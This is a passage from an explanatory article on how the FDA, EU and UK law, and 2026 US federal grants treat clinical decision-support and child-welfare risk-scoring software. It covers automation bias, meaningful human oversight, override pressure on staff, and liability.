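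The FDA treats urgent decisions much as before. In 2022 it excluded them under the third criterion. It now excludes them mainly under the fourth, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The 24-hour example is the closest thing to a cut-off. A sepsis system that recommends doses for the next four hours would almost certainly be regulated, even if it listed several doses.

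Supporters of the change say the old rule forced developers to invent choices. Frier Levitt, another law firm, reports the criticism that tools had to include "artificial choice" even where guidelines pointed to one best path. If only one antibiotic will work, adding two worse ones to the screen just creates more chances for error. The sepsis experiment also found no evidence that a list protects physicians from bad advice. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The complaint about the citation is fair, but newer trials have also found that people follow wrong advice.

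The main argument against the change is that a developer now gains by deciding that only one option is appropriate, and the FDA will not check that decision before the product goes on sale. A doctor who sees one drug may also not realise that the developer left out others it had considered. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) notes that the FDA did not invite public comment first, although the size of the changes suggests that it should have, and that this might give opponents grounds to challenge the guidance in court.

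These rules barely apply to child protection. The FDA counts clinical social workers as health care professionals, so its guidance could cover a tool that helps them treat a client's depression. But the guidance doesn't cover a hotline score, because the score predicts a child's removal from home rather than a disease. European data protection law isn't limited to tools that deal with disease.

### When a score counts as a decision

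Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. An agency might expect to avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision.

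In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit rating company. SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it had calculated her score, and argued that it only produced scores while lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have had no protection from either company, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have made a decision.

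If a European council used a score like Allegheny County's, the score would be automated, and an investigation would probably affect a family significantly. It would be harder to establish whether supervisors draw strongly on the score. In the tool's first full year in Allegheny County, supervisors investigated 63% of the referrals it flagged as "mandatory", well short of almost all.

However, the rate of agreement is a poor measure of reliance. Suppose supervisors investigate 95 of every 100 flagged families. The score made almost no difference if they would have investigated 93 of them without it, but it changed most of the decisions if they would have investigated only 40. An agency can find out which is true by hiding the score in a random sample of cases, as the Colorado trial did. Teams in that trial were about as likely to investigate a high-scoring child with the score as without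 it, which suggests that they did not rely on it heavily. That average would not help the council much against a parent who could show that the supervisor in her case had simply deferred to the score.

In New York City's design, the specialists who carry out the extra reviews do not see the scores, which should limit automation bias. But if the software alone picks the cases, that choice is still automated, and under European law a family could object if the extra review affected it significantly. A review that led to new interviews with relatives might have such an effect, while one that only covered paperwork probably would not.

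The SCHUFA judgment concerned loans, so applying it to care is an inference, though Article 22 is not limited to contracts. If the judgment did apply, a child protection agency could hardly rely on consent, because a parent who fears losing her child is not free to refuse. The agency would need a law that authorised the automated decision and protected the family. Decisions based on health data must meet even stricter conditions.

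### Europe's oversight duty and Britain's change

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to build them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Developers must also design them to help that person stay aware of automation bias. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness alone may not help much, since even physicians trained in AI did worse when some of its suggestions were wrong.

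The high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential services, including health care. A tool that helped a council allocate home care would probably be covered. A hotline score is less clearly covered, because it is used to select families for investigation, not to assess their eligibility for a service. Many medical devices that contain AI are high-risk under a separate part of the Act.

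Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Until then, Article 22 is the more useful protection for someone who objects to a score.

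Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations leave most significant decisions to software if they tell the person affected and allow them to comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful" human involvement, and organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling when judging whether involvement is meaningful. A social worker who approves every recommendation without reading the file would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

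Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. Care files contain a lot of this data, so the change gives councils less new freedom than it gives lenders. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, because the Court of Justice issued it after Britain left the EU.

### The American grants of 2026

No comparable federal rule covers risk scores in American child welfare, so the conditions attached to federal money matter more. In August 2026 the Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency that funds much of this work, chose eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation to share $6 million over three years. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that some will use models to sort hotline calls, while others will work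 on foster placements or reducing paperwork.

Alex Adams, who heads the agency, told StateScoop that all the projects focus on "decision support, not decision making". According to Nextgov's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), the Justice Department was reportedly scrutinising Allegheny County's tool in 2023, and the county offered a similar defence, that staff make the final decisions. The strength of that defence depends on what the staff can see and how free they are to disagree with the tool.

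The Administration for Children and Families' funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), requires agencies to combine models with professional judgement. They must also plan how to recalibrate the model, how to set and review risk thresholds, and when staff can override them. But the notice does not specify what a worker must be able to see before she overrides a score, or how much time she should have, so an agency could comply by showing her only the score and a box to tick.

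The requirements for evaluation are weaker. An application could earn up to 120 points, including 40 for the experience of the agency and its partners and 10 for its evaluation plan. Joining, or promising to join, a federal foster care initiative called A Home for Every Child also earned 10. Applicants had to describe how they would track activities and outcomes and state what share of the money would go to evaluation, but the notice set no minimum share and included no request for a comparison group. A state could still create one by randomly hiding some of the software's scores, as the Colorado trial did, and this would take little more than a software change.

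Federal officials also plan to follow the pilots alongside data from A Home for Every Child, which aims to have at least one available foster home for each child who needs one. The ratio of homes to children is a poor measure of safety, because it improves whenever an agency removes fewer children, even if the agency leaves some children in homes it should have removed them from.

The grantees may find it hard to study racial gaps. The notice rewards experience with "ethical and equity considerations", but it also bars spending on diversity and equity activities, including research, as far as the law permits. A cautious state might not use the grant to test whether its score treats Black and white families alike.

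The Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) argues for the models, citing randomised trials as evidence that they could improve safety and reduce disparities. The Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services also plans to use its models for placing children and returning them to their parents, whereas the Colorado trial tested only screening decisions. States that won no grant can still claim half of certain costs from the federal government, so the tools may spread before the pilots produce results.

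### What makes it the practitioner's decision

The FDA's advice on the fourth criterion gives the most detailed official account of what a practitioner should be able to review. The developer should state whom the tool is for and what information it uses, and explain in plain language how it built and tested the tool, and on which patients, so that doctors can judge whether their own patients are similar. For each patient, the screen should show the relevant facts and mark any that are missing.

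In the FDA's examples, a tool that ranks cancer drugs is exempt if it gives the doctor the full studies, identifies those that best match her patient and shows the warnings for each drug. A tool that ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but omits this information, is a regulated device. An American version of PETRUSHKA would have to meet this standard to be exempt. Even then, it might not qualify, because patients also use the screen and software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a device.

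Few doctors will read a set of trial reports during an appointment, and the FDA warns against overloading them. The most useful information is whatever could change the decision, such as a missing blood test or a trial that excluded people of the patient's age. In child protection, it might be who made the earlier reports. Whoever makes the decision also needs enough time to use this information and the authority to act on it.

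When advice causes harm, a court will usually ask what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done. Few reported cases involve AI, but following the software is unlikely to be a complete defence. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternatives to the treatment they recommend. A doctor who discusses PETRUSHKA's three drugs may therefore also have to mention talking therapy. In 2023, the same court held that doctors can use their professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion would support that judgement.

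This standard can discourage doctors from following good but unusual advice. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients would do badly on the standard drug and 15 would do badly on one that the software recommends. A doctor who prescribes the standard drug can defend all 20 bad results by pointing to normal practice. If she follows the software, five fewer patients do badly, but she may have to justify an unusual choice to each of the 15 who still do. It is safest for her to follow the software only when it recommends what she would have done anyway, which removes most of its value.

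In child protection, supervisors are under pressure to follow high scores. Suppose a supervisor makes careful checks and decides not to investigate 50 flagged families. If she is right about 49 of them, one child will still come to harm, and the file will show that she overruled a warning. Had she investigated all 50, the 49 unnecessary visits would probably not have led to an official inquiry into her decisions. Allegheny County requires supervisors to justify an override in writing, which protects a careful supervisor by recording what she knew at the time but also makes overriding the score the riskier choice for her career. An agency could reduce that pressure by also reviewing a sample of cases in which staff followed the score and it was wrong.

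Hospitals and manufacturers may be responsible as well as practitioners. A hospital that buys an unsuitable tool or leaves doctors no time to check it has made its own mistake. Arnold & Porter's lawyers note that liability for malfunctions and misread results remains an issue whether or not the FDA reviews a product. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will explicitly cover software, so a patient harmed by a defective program will be able to claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence.

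To assign responsibility fairly, investigators need to know what was on the screen when the practitioner decided. That may be hard to establish later, because developers retrain their models and a language model can answer the same question differently the next day. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The Allegheny score predicts removals up to two years ahead, so an agency that kept its logs for only the minimum period could delete the evidence before anyone knew the decision had gone wrong.
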